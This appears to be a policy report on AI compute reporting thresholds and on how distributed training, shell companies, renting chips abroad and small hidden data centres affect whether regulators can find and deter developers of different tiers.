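# Which AI developers compute reporting rules can deter, and what to use for the rest

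## What compute reporting rules ask for, and what distributed training changes

A compute reporting rule is a legal or treaty duty to declare a large AI training run, the resulting model, or a large group of chips to a government or an international body. "Compute" means computing power. To train a model, a developer uses specialised chips to process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine how the model behaves. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, each of which is called a FLOP. The largest runs so far exceed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

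The European Union and California already impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, and a group of researchers has drafted a treaty with much lower limits. The case for counting compute was based on a single company training a model in one very large building, and developers have started to move away from that setup.

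### Why governments count compute

Part of the reason is practical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that an authority can check limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, the strongest ("frontier") models need thousands of them, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. The largest runs also use a lot of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts their power demand at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. A site like that needs permits and a grid connection, so somebody outside the company already knows about it.

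Compute also gives an early, rough idea of what a model will be able to do. A developer has to secure the chips before the training run starts, when there is no model yet to test.

There are two ways to estimate a run's total, which the European Commission's research centre sets out in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they actually reached, and by the running time. The parameter-based method starts from the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data: two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out the correction. So:

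total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI guidelines gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens. One method uses the data centre's records and the other uses the developer's, so an overseer who has both can check one estimate against the other. The estimates are harder to make for complex model designs.

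Compute is only a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data allow a run of a given size to produce a more capable model each year. Their examples of near-frontier models from 2025 are DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both fall below every training threshold now in law.

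### Training thresholds and cluster thresholds

A training threshold is the total FLOP above which a training run or model falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The act presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider may argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission may also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

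A cluster threshold requires owners to register any group of connected chips above a set size. That size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would provide the same computing capacity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, goes beyond registration and would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

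A training threshold puts the reporting duty on the developer, who may be the only one who knows the full details of the training. With a cluster threshold, the duty falls on whoever owns or runs the chips, and it applies before anyone has trained anything. This gives earlier warning, but it also covers chips that only run finished models for customers.

President Biden signed US Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre.

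| Rule | Training threshold | Cluster threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | None | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | None | Amended in March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
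| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | None | Signed in July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models built mainly on biological sequence data) | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | History: October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Ban above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | Proposal from 2025 |

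The European threshold of 10^25 is under the most pressure. In August 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, though tens of models looked set to pass the threshold within months. EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, but the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still has 10^25. Enforcement has begun with that threshold in place. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

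Whether 10^25 is now too low depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as training runs get bigger, while one meant to catch any model above a fixed level of danger has to fall, because reaching that level takes less compute every year. Scher and colleagues set their limits with the second purpose in mind, which is partly why those limits are so far below the statutory ones. The AI Act leans towards the first, since it compares models with the most advanced ones and requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology develops.

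The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as essentially a national framework, which the three states created without federal action.

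New York counts the compute used in the initial training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois uses the same wording. Counting the later stages matters more as developers use a larger share of their compute on them.

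The state laws are only loosely reporting rules for training runs. Under the EU act, a developer may have to notify the Commission during training. New York's act requires a public transparency report when the developer deploys the model, meaning makes it available to others. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The closest thing to advance registration is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This registers the company rather than individual training runs, which works well enough when the state already knows which companies to expect but does little to identify unknown developers.

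### Training in many places at once

Engineers used to call any training run that used several chips "distributed training". Every large run now does, so the term no longer distinguishes one large run from another. Policy writers have also used it interchangeably with "decentralised training". Kryś and colleagues propose separating the two terms according to who controls the run.

In distributed training, one central organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, though neither company has published the distances between its data centres. Developers distribute training mostly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and it is easier to supply several medium-sized sites than a single very large one.

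In decentralised training, many parties contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates the run. The startup Prime Intellect came close to this in 2024, when it trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Full decentralisation is still an aim, and as of mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that had achieved it. Most arrangements keep either a central server that combines the results or an organisation that assigns the work, so an overseer could usually still find someone to contact.

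Both kinds of training use data parallelism. The developer makes several copies of the model and gives each copy a different portion of the data. Each copy computes its own adjustments to the parameters. The copies then synchronise, meaning they exchange and combine their adjustments so that they all continue from the same parameters. Synchronising used to require so much traffic that the chips had to be close together and connected by very fast cabling. Newer methods need far less communication between sites, often by a factor of up to 500, so an ordinary internet connection might be able to carry the traffic.

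How much this matters for the strongest models is still unsettled. The decentralised models that Kryś and colleagues examined did worse on standard tests than conventional models of similar size, and they could not tell whether the training method was the cause. INTELLECT-1 was also small, with ten billion parameters and roughly one trillion training tokens. By the formula above, that is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. However, startups in the field had raised around $145 million by 2025, and volunteers have pooled chips on a large scale before. Folding@home, which simulates protein folding, had some 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, though that work is very different from training a model.

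With the newer methods, a run spread over ten sites still needs as many operations as the same run in one building, and companies with huge numbers of chips can adopt any improvement that smaller projects discover. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect compute to stay relevant to governance. A training threshold still measures the same thing, but it is harder to find out that someone has crossed it, because each site is smaller and less conspicuous than one big site would be. Distributed training weakens cluster thresholds more directly, because a definition like the one in Executive Order 14110 covers one data centre at a time and does not add up the sites that take part in a single run.

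This problem is manageable when a large, known company does the distributed training, because the company is still one legal person with an address and the same duty to report. With decentralised training, it is also unclear who should report. The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the entity that develops a model or has it developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name. New York's definition of a "person" includes any "group of persons acting in concert", so a loose collective that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations could in principle count as a frontier developer, but the definition does not specify which of several thousand contributors would have to file the report.

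### Compute structuring

A developer might also try to avoid reporting a training run by splitting it into parts that each stay under the reporting threshold, which is called compute structuring. The term echoes banking, where "structuring" is the offence of breaking up a large cash deposit so that no single piece triggers a report. Kryś and colleagues judge that the newer training methods make compute structuring significantly more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

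Structuring may not remove the legal duty to report. The EU act counts the cumulative compute behind a model, and New York and Illinois add the compute from later stages to that of the first, so a developer that splits a run into ten pieces must still report it. If it doesn't, structuring only hides the breach, which is a problem for the developer only if somebody can uncover it and the authority can then respond in a way the developer minds.

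Any reporting rule relies on an authority being able to find developers and penalise them, and developers differ enormously in how exposed they are to each. A listed company with European customers and a very large data centre is easy to find and has a great deal to lose. A foreign intelligence service may be quite visible but have nothing at stake in a Californian court. California's legislators recognised part of this difficulty when they passed SB 53, acknowledging in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone designing a rule therefore has to work out which actors an authority can both find and penalise before choosing a threshold in FLOP.

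## Sorting actors by resources and by exposure to the law

An overseer can sort AI developers by the largest training run each could pay for and staff, and by their exposure, meaning what each could lose within reach of the authority that makes the rule. Actors with similar resources and similar exposure form a tier. Money is the better place to start because it rules out almost everybody, and the overseer doesn't have to look into those actors any further.

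### What run the actor could pay for and staff

A company's yearly spending on compute overstates the size of its normal training runs. Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, estimated the share that went to final runs at OpenAI and at two smaller companies from China, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 (roughly $480 million), 23% of MiniMax's $141 million (roughly $32 million) and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million (roughly $27 million). Each amount was spread over all the models the company released in the period.

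To sort actors, though, the overseer needs to know what each could do if it tried, and the whole budget is a closer measure of that. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost. Someone planning a single run could skip most of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not, so it is hard to say how much copying saves.

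Staff are harder to count than money. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that few researchers can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This scarcity mainly helps detect actors who want to lead. An actor content to reproduce a published method a year late needs good engineers, who are much more common. Barnett also expects restrictions on human researchers to lose much of their effect if AI systems can automate the research. A test based on headcount would become less useful for the same reason.

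### What the actor could lose

An actor may be exposed to the law in one way but not in others. A company may need a licence to import chips or to sell in a market, and the authority can refuse it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a scheme based on this power to refuse, in which governments let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight.

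Cloud contracts may matter even more. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so an order to those partners could stop both companies' research and products. Investors can leave, and a listed company has to disclose a good deal to keep them, which is how MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending became public. An authority can also fine a company, seize any assets within the authority's reach, or prosecute people. Prosecution works on anyone who lives in the country or wants to travel there, even if their employer owns nothing.

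Exposure also depends on which authority is enforcing the rules. MiniMax has a lot to lose in Hong Kong and perhaps very little in California, so each authority has to sort developers by exposure for itself.

Sorting by resources alone would miss differences in exposure to the law. A rich government and a rich listed company can pay for the same run, but the company's directors may face prosecution for hiding it, while a foreign government faces no such threat. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed the models it believed had used more than 10^25 FLOP, and gave the same estimate, 1.1 × 10^25, for one model each from Mistral, Huawei and Aramco. An EU or American reporting duty would affect these three companies very differently. Mistral is a French company with its headquarters inside the EU. Huawei has been under American export restrictions since 2019, so the threat of another one carries less weight.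 Aramco is an oil company that the Saudi state controls, and it sells to customers all over the world.

California's SB 53 sorts developers mostly by resources. Legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Revenue is some guide to a developer's exposure to the law, since a company that earns money has customers to lose, but a government laboratory or a billionaire's private project may sell nothing.

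Security research offers a precedent for ranking actors. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines five categories of attacker who might steal a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The lowest category is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The second has several weeks and $10,000, the third is ten professionals with several months and $1 million, and the fourth is a hundred people with a year and $10 million. The highest is a thousand experts with years to spend, up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. RAND combines skill, money and infrastructure into a single scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification. The scale leaves out exposure to the law, which is reasonable for someone defending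 a server, who mainly needs to know how capable the attacker is. The omission would be serious for a reporting rule. For example, the middle category groups disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the employee has a job, a home and a passport to lose.

### The tiers

Adding exposure to resources gives five tiers. The dollar boundaries are rough, and they come from the cost of runs at the various thresholds.

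| Tier | Largest run it could pay for | What it could lose | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small actors | Less than 10^24 FLOP | Varies, but few rules need to reach them | Hobbyists, most university groups |
| Intermediate actors | About $2 million to a few hundred million dollars | Anything from almost nothing to a whole business | Start-ups, wealthy individuals, mid-sized cloud firms, well-funded criminal groups |
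| Frontier companies | The largest runs anyone does | Customers, chip supply, cloud contracts, investors | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |
| States inside an agreement | Up to the frontier | The agreement's benefits and the other members' cooperation | Governments that have joined |
| Non-party states | Up to the frontier, if they can get the chips | Trade, chip imports, diplomatic relations | Governments that have stayed out |

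Actors in the intermediate tier vary in how exposed they are to the law. Kryś and colleagues found that, of the start-ups working on decentralised training, Nous Research had raised $50 million by 2025, Gensyn $43 million and Prime Intellect $20 million. All three have outside investors, so an authority has someone to approach. A mid-sized cloud firm depends on its chip supplier and would suffer badly if deliveries stopped. A wealthy individual may have plenty of assets but can move abroad and take them along.

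A fine for an unfiled report will hardly deter a criminal group that already risks long prison sentences. But such groups may be rare in this tier. RAND's category for criminal syndicates, which also includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, assumes a budget of up to $1 million for one operation, half the price of the cheapest run in the tier. The comparison is loose because RAND's figure is a budget for hacking.

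An intermediate budget can still buy a strong model. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest among models with downloadable weights on a measure of hacking ability, matching the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The $216 million in Z.ai's filing covers the year to mid-2025, and the company may well spend more now.

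States that join an agreement have promised to report and want the other members to do the same. Even so, Barnett warns that governments may keep many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them. Barnett thinks diplomatic pressure, economic pressure or the threat of force might manage a small number of states that don't comply, but that tracking could become infeasible if those states hold enough untracked hardware. Unless it trains models on the state's orders, a private company based in a non-party state belongs in one of the company tiers, with its exposure to the law assessed separately.

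### Whether there are still only a dozen frontier companies

The frontier tier is practical to oversee because it contains so few companies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that international governance could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, but warned that the case for this would weaken if distributed training advanced. A year later, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reported that compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued it had not weakened much, because spreading a training run over more data centres does not increase the number of companies that own them. Enough small data centres to train a frontier model would still cost millions if not billions of dollars, and only around a dozen companies own that much compute. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers know who rents large amounts of compute from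 them, and could share that information to detect anyone splitting a run among several providers.

Newer data mostly support the number. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

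Ownership misses some of the most important developers, though, because they rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
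| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide up their chips. Adding OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI to the five big owners makes eight companies. The largest Chinese developers might bring the total to about a dozen, but it is hard to tell how many belong in the group. The Chinese companies' five per cent share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then is about a million, less than Anthropic alone used. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese laboratories.

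A dozen is still a fair, perhaps generous, estimate of how many companies could train at the frontier, but it is a poor guide to how many developers a fixed threshold will catch. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers, and its researchers could not confidently rule out 22 more models. Only two entries, one from xAI and one from Anthropic, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

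A gap in the ownership data matters more for oversight than the exact length of the list. Owners other than the five American ones and the Chinese companies hold just under a quarter of the world's AI compute, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. Some of this belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of the other owners. An owner with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 2% of that quarter. According to Epoch AI, a million H100-equivalents is enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so 100,000 should be enough for a few.

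The top five developers probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, to running openly available models, and to other uses such as recommending videos. Most of that use is harmless, but much of the compute belongs to owners who could in principle rent it to an intermediate actor.

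This makes the second half of Heim and Pilz's argument, that few owners means easy monitoring, less secure than the first, because it relies on cloud providers knowing who their customers really are. Transformer's article also raises the possibility that a developer that relies more heavily on reinforcement learning may not need large sites or big fibre connections, because reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips than the earlier stage of training. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was all highly uncertain.

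### Four hard cases

If a private laboratory has state backing, the overseer should count the government's money as the laboratory's own when estimating how large a training run it could afford. That will often make it a frontier company, or an intermediate actor if the backing is modest. It stays in the company tiers as long as it has customers, contracts or staff that the authority can reach. It moves to one of the state tiers if the government would cover any penalty, or can order a run and forbid the laboratory to report it.

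Formal ownership is a weak guide to which of these applies. Aramco is mostly state-owned but has a worldwide business to protect, while a nominally private laboratory that works only for its own defence ministry may have nothing abroad. Knowing who paid for the chips and where the revenue comes from would help more. A home government that has joined an agreement also answers to the other members for what the laboratory does.

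**A foreign firm renting chips in a third country.** In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The business magazine Caijing reported his claim in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (roughly, "The risks for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute are rising"). Renting chips this way was mostly legal at the time, because American export rules dealt with shipments of goods. People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese firms had settled on training abroad and running the finished models at home. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was mapping the practice by August.

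Such a firm is usually an intermediate actor. It has little direct exposure to US law but a good deal of indirect exposure, because the data centre operator it rents from wants to keep buying American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, used this indirect exposure in November. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop firms from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts linked data centres together. This closes part of the gap that single-site definitions leave for distributed training.

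Chinese firms evidently care about this access. Days before the rule came out, they were rushing to rent Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The firm's tier would change if it rented enough capacity for a frontier run or turned out to be training for its government. Its exposure to the law would fall if it had enough chips at home that it didn't need to rent.

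**A shell company buying for someone else** has almost no legal exposure of its own, since its owner can abandon it and set up another. It belongs in the tier of whoever will use the chips, which could be any of the five. Until the overseer knows who that is, it can use the size of the order to estimate the minimum resources behind it. The company's age is of very little help. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud firm founded in 2023, won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

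A shell company's directors and supplier have more to lose than the company itself, because the directors can face prosecution and the supplier can lose the right to sell. Caijing notes that hiding the real controller behind an offshore company, and giving a cloud provider false documents, could already bring criminal liability when renting openly was mostly legal. The most useful facts are therefore who supplied the money and who logs in to the chips. A know-your-customer check, in which a cloud provider establishes who its customer is and who owns it, should reveal at least who supplied the money. The November rule also covers changes of use after the original sale, even by a holder who took no part in that sale, so a respectable first buyer does not guarantee compliance.

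**An open collective with no single operator.** Kryś and colleagues describe a fully decentralised run in which anyone could add chips without central approval. Contributors would check each other's work with cryptographic proofs, and the run would continue if some of them left. Together they might have the resources of an intermediate actor, but each would have only a small actor's exposure to the law. An authority could penalise one contributor without stopping the run, and might consider the penalty unfair, since a person who lends a single graphics card has no say over the model.

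Companies still sponsor the existing projects, so for now the collective counts as an intermediate actor and the overseer can ask the sponsor for a report. If the sponsor withdrew, the overseer would want to know who still maintained the software, who chose the training data and who held any common funds, because those people might be able to answer for the run. If a handful of firms supplied most of the chips, the overseer could treat those firms as ordinary intermediate actors and leave the hobbyists alone.

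## How large a run each threshold implies, and what can be seen from outside

To find out which tiers a training threshold would reach, an overseer has to convert FLOP into chips and money. The overseer can also use the number of chips to estimate roughly how much electricity the run would draw, and so whether outsiders could notice it.

### From total FLOP to chips

The hardware-based method of estimating a run's total also works in reverse, to give the number of chips that a run of a given size needs:

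chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (running time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, is well below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion. Over 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, each H100 contributes about 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,400 of them.

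| Total FLOP | H100s for a 120-day run | Approximate power | Rental at $2.50 an hour | Rental at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (ban in the draft treaty) | 240 | 0.24 megawatts | $1.8 million | $2.1 million |
| 10^25 (EU) | 2,400 | 2.4 megawatts | $17.5 million | $21 million |
| 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois) | 24,000 | 24 megawatts | $175 million | $207 million |

The power column assumes one kilowatt per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts. That ratio is still about right for the largest sites in operation. By Epoch AI's figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of computing equipment, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 0.8.

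The higher of the two rental prices is the more recent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. The price depends a good deal on the measure used. In mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so crossing the same legal threshold became 38% more expensive in five months.

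Buying the hardware costs several times as much as renting it for one run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including buildings. At that rate, a site for the 10^25 run would cost around $90 million and a site for the 10^26 run over $900 million. The figure is for very large data centres and may not hold for small ones. Even so, an intermediate actor who wants to train one model will normally rent.

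### What moves the numbers

A longer run needs fewer chips, but renting them costs about the same because the total number of chip-hours doesn't change. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 98,000 H100s to finish in 30 days, or about 8,000 to finish in a year. The drawback of waiting is that algorithms improve in the meantime, which matters a lot to a company racing for the frontier and much less to an actor who only needs a model that is good enough.

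The number format matters as much as the schedule. Chips can train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 perform 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice the rate used in the table. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs now use them. If utilisation stays at 40%, every chip count and rental cost in the table halves, and a 120-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 12,000 H100s. If utilisation falls to 30%, the developer needs a third more chips.

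A training run needs fewer physical chips if they are newer, but the same number of H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so about 10,600 TPUv7s could replace the 24,000 H100s in the table. A rule that counted physical chips would go out of date with each new generation.

Newer chips don't always make a run cheaper, though. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, 3.2 times the price of an H100, so it would have to do more than 3.2 times the work to save the developer money. The ratio was only about two in September, according to prices in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (roughly, "AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's old H100 scarce; rents up 22%"). The two reports may measure prices differently, but a shortage of new chips can evidently remove much of their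 cost advantage. An overseer who sets a tier boundary in dollars should expect to revise it often.

### Three problems for the enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper about international agreements that limit AI training. They divide enforcement into three sub-problems:

- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition** means making sure that new chips only go to places the authority monitors.
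- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.
- **Preventing escape from the control regime** means making sure that monitored chips don't do forbidden work.

For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether the available methods would still work if the threshold fell and a violation needed fewer chips. They think an authority could still track each new chip from the factory, whatever the threshold, because very few companies make the essential parts. ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does nearly all of the advanced manufacturing. Monitoring declared chips would also still work, since inspectors in a known building can check them one by one and, as a last resort, cut the power. In both cases enforcement gets more expensive as the rule covers more actors, but Koopmanschap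 and Barten find no size at which the methods stop working.

Hidden capacity is the exception, because a small site looks much like an ordinary building and there are far more ordinary buildings of that size to search. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is the first of the three to fail as thresholds come down. They also compared eight existing proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring declared chips.

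The argument covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or diplomatic obstacles, which may well cause problems sooner than technical ones. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which decentralised projects might use.

Detection is harder under the reporting laws now in force. They rely on developers to come forward and don't set up any system for tracking chips, so an authority can't assume it already knows where most of the hardware is. The authority also has much more to detect than secret facilities, because a developer who rents chips openly but never files a report is hidden from it too.

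### How small a site outsiders can find

Outsiders can identify large AI data centres without any legal powers, as Epoch AI does for its database. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and building permits, then looks for the site in satellite images. It distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

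The researchers also use cooling equipment to estimate a site's total computing capacity. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so they count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and work back to the power of the computing equipment. To convert that power into computing capacity, they infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

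That partly answers an objection from Heim and Pilz. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that they argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The number and type must still be inferred. But the report also compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with companies' announcements, and found discrepancies. An overseer could check a declaration in the same way.

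Epoch AI's coverage of AI facilities has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite it as having located facilities with 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. In late November, its database had 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment in total. The remaining capacity isn't necessarily hard to find, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, covers mostly the United States, and generally leaves out facilities that opened before 2024.

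Being able to find large data centres is little evidence that small ones can be found. Epoch AI warns that it may have missed a significant amount of compute spread across the many data centres below 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists mainly studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack a clear visual signature.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection floor much lower, at about 10 megawatts or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is Joshua Clymer's software for identifying data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the software's true limit could be anywhere in that range.

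They acknowledge that the figure comes from a single open-source analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect. The floor could also be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-alarm rate, and that rate would determine whether an authority could search a whole country this way. If the software wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, a search of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads. Some large sites may also go undetected. Epoch AI knows of a design without obvious outdoor cooling that can hold tens of thousands of chips, though it expects such buildings to become less practical as chips draw more power.

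Smaller sites are harder to spot from outside because their cooling equipment is less unusual. Removing ten megawatts of heat takes large equipment, which looks out of place on a modest building. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site a tenth as powerful can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and the smallest sites have nothing distinctive on the outside.

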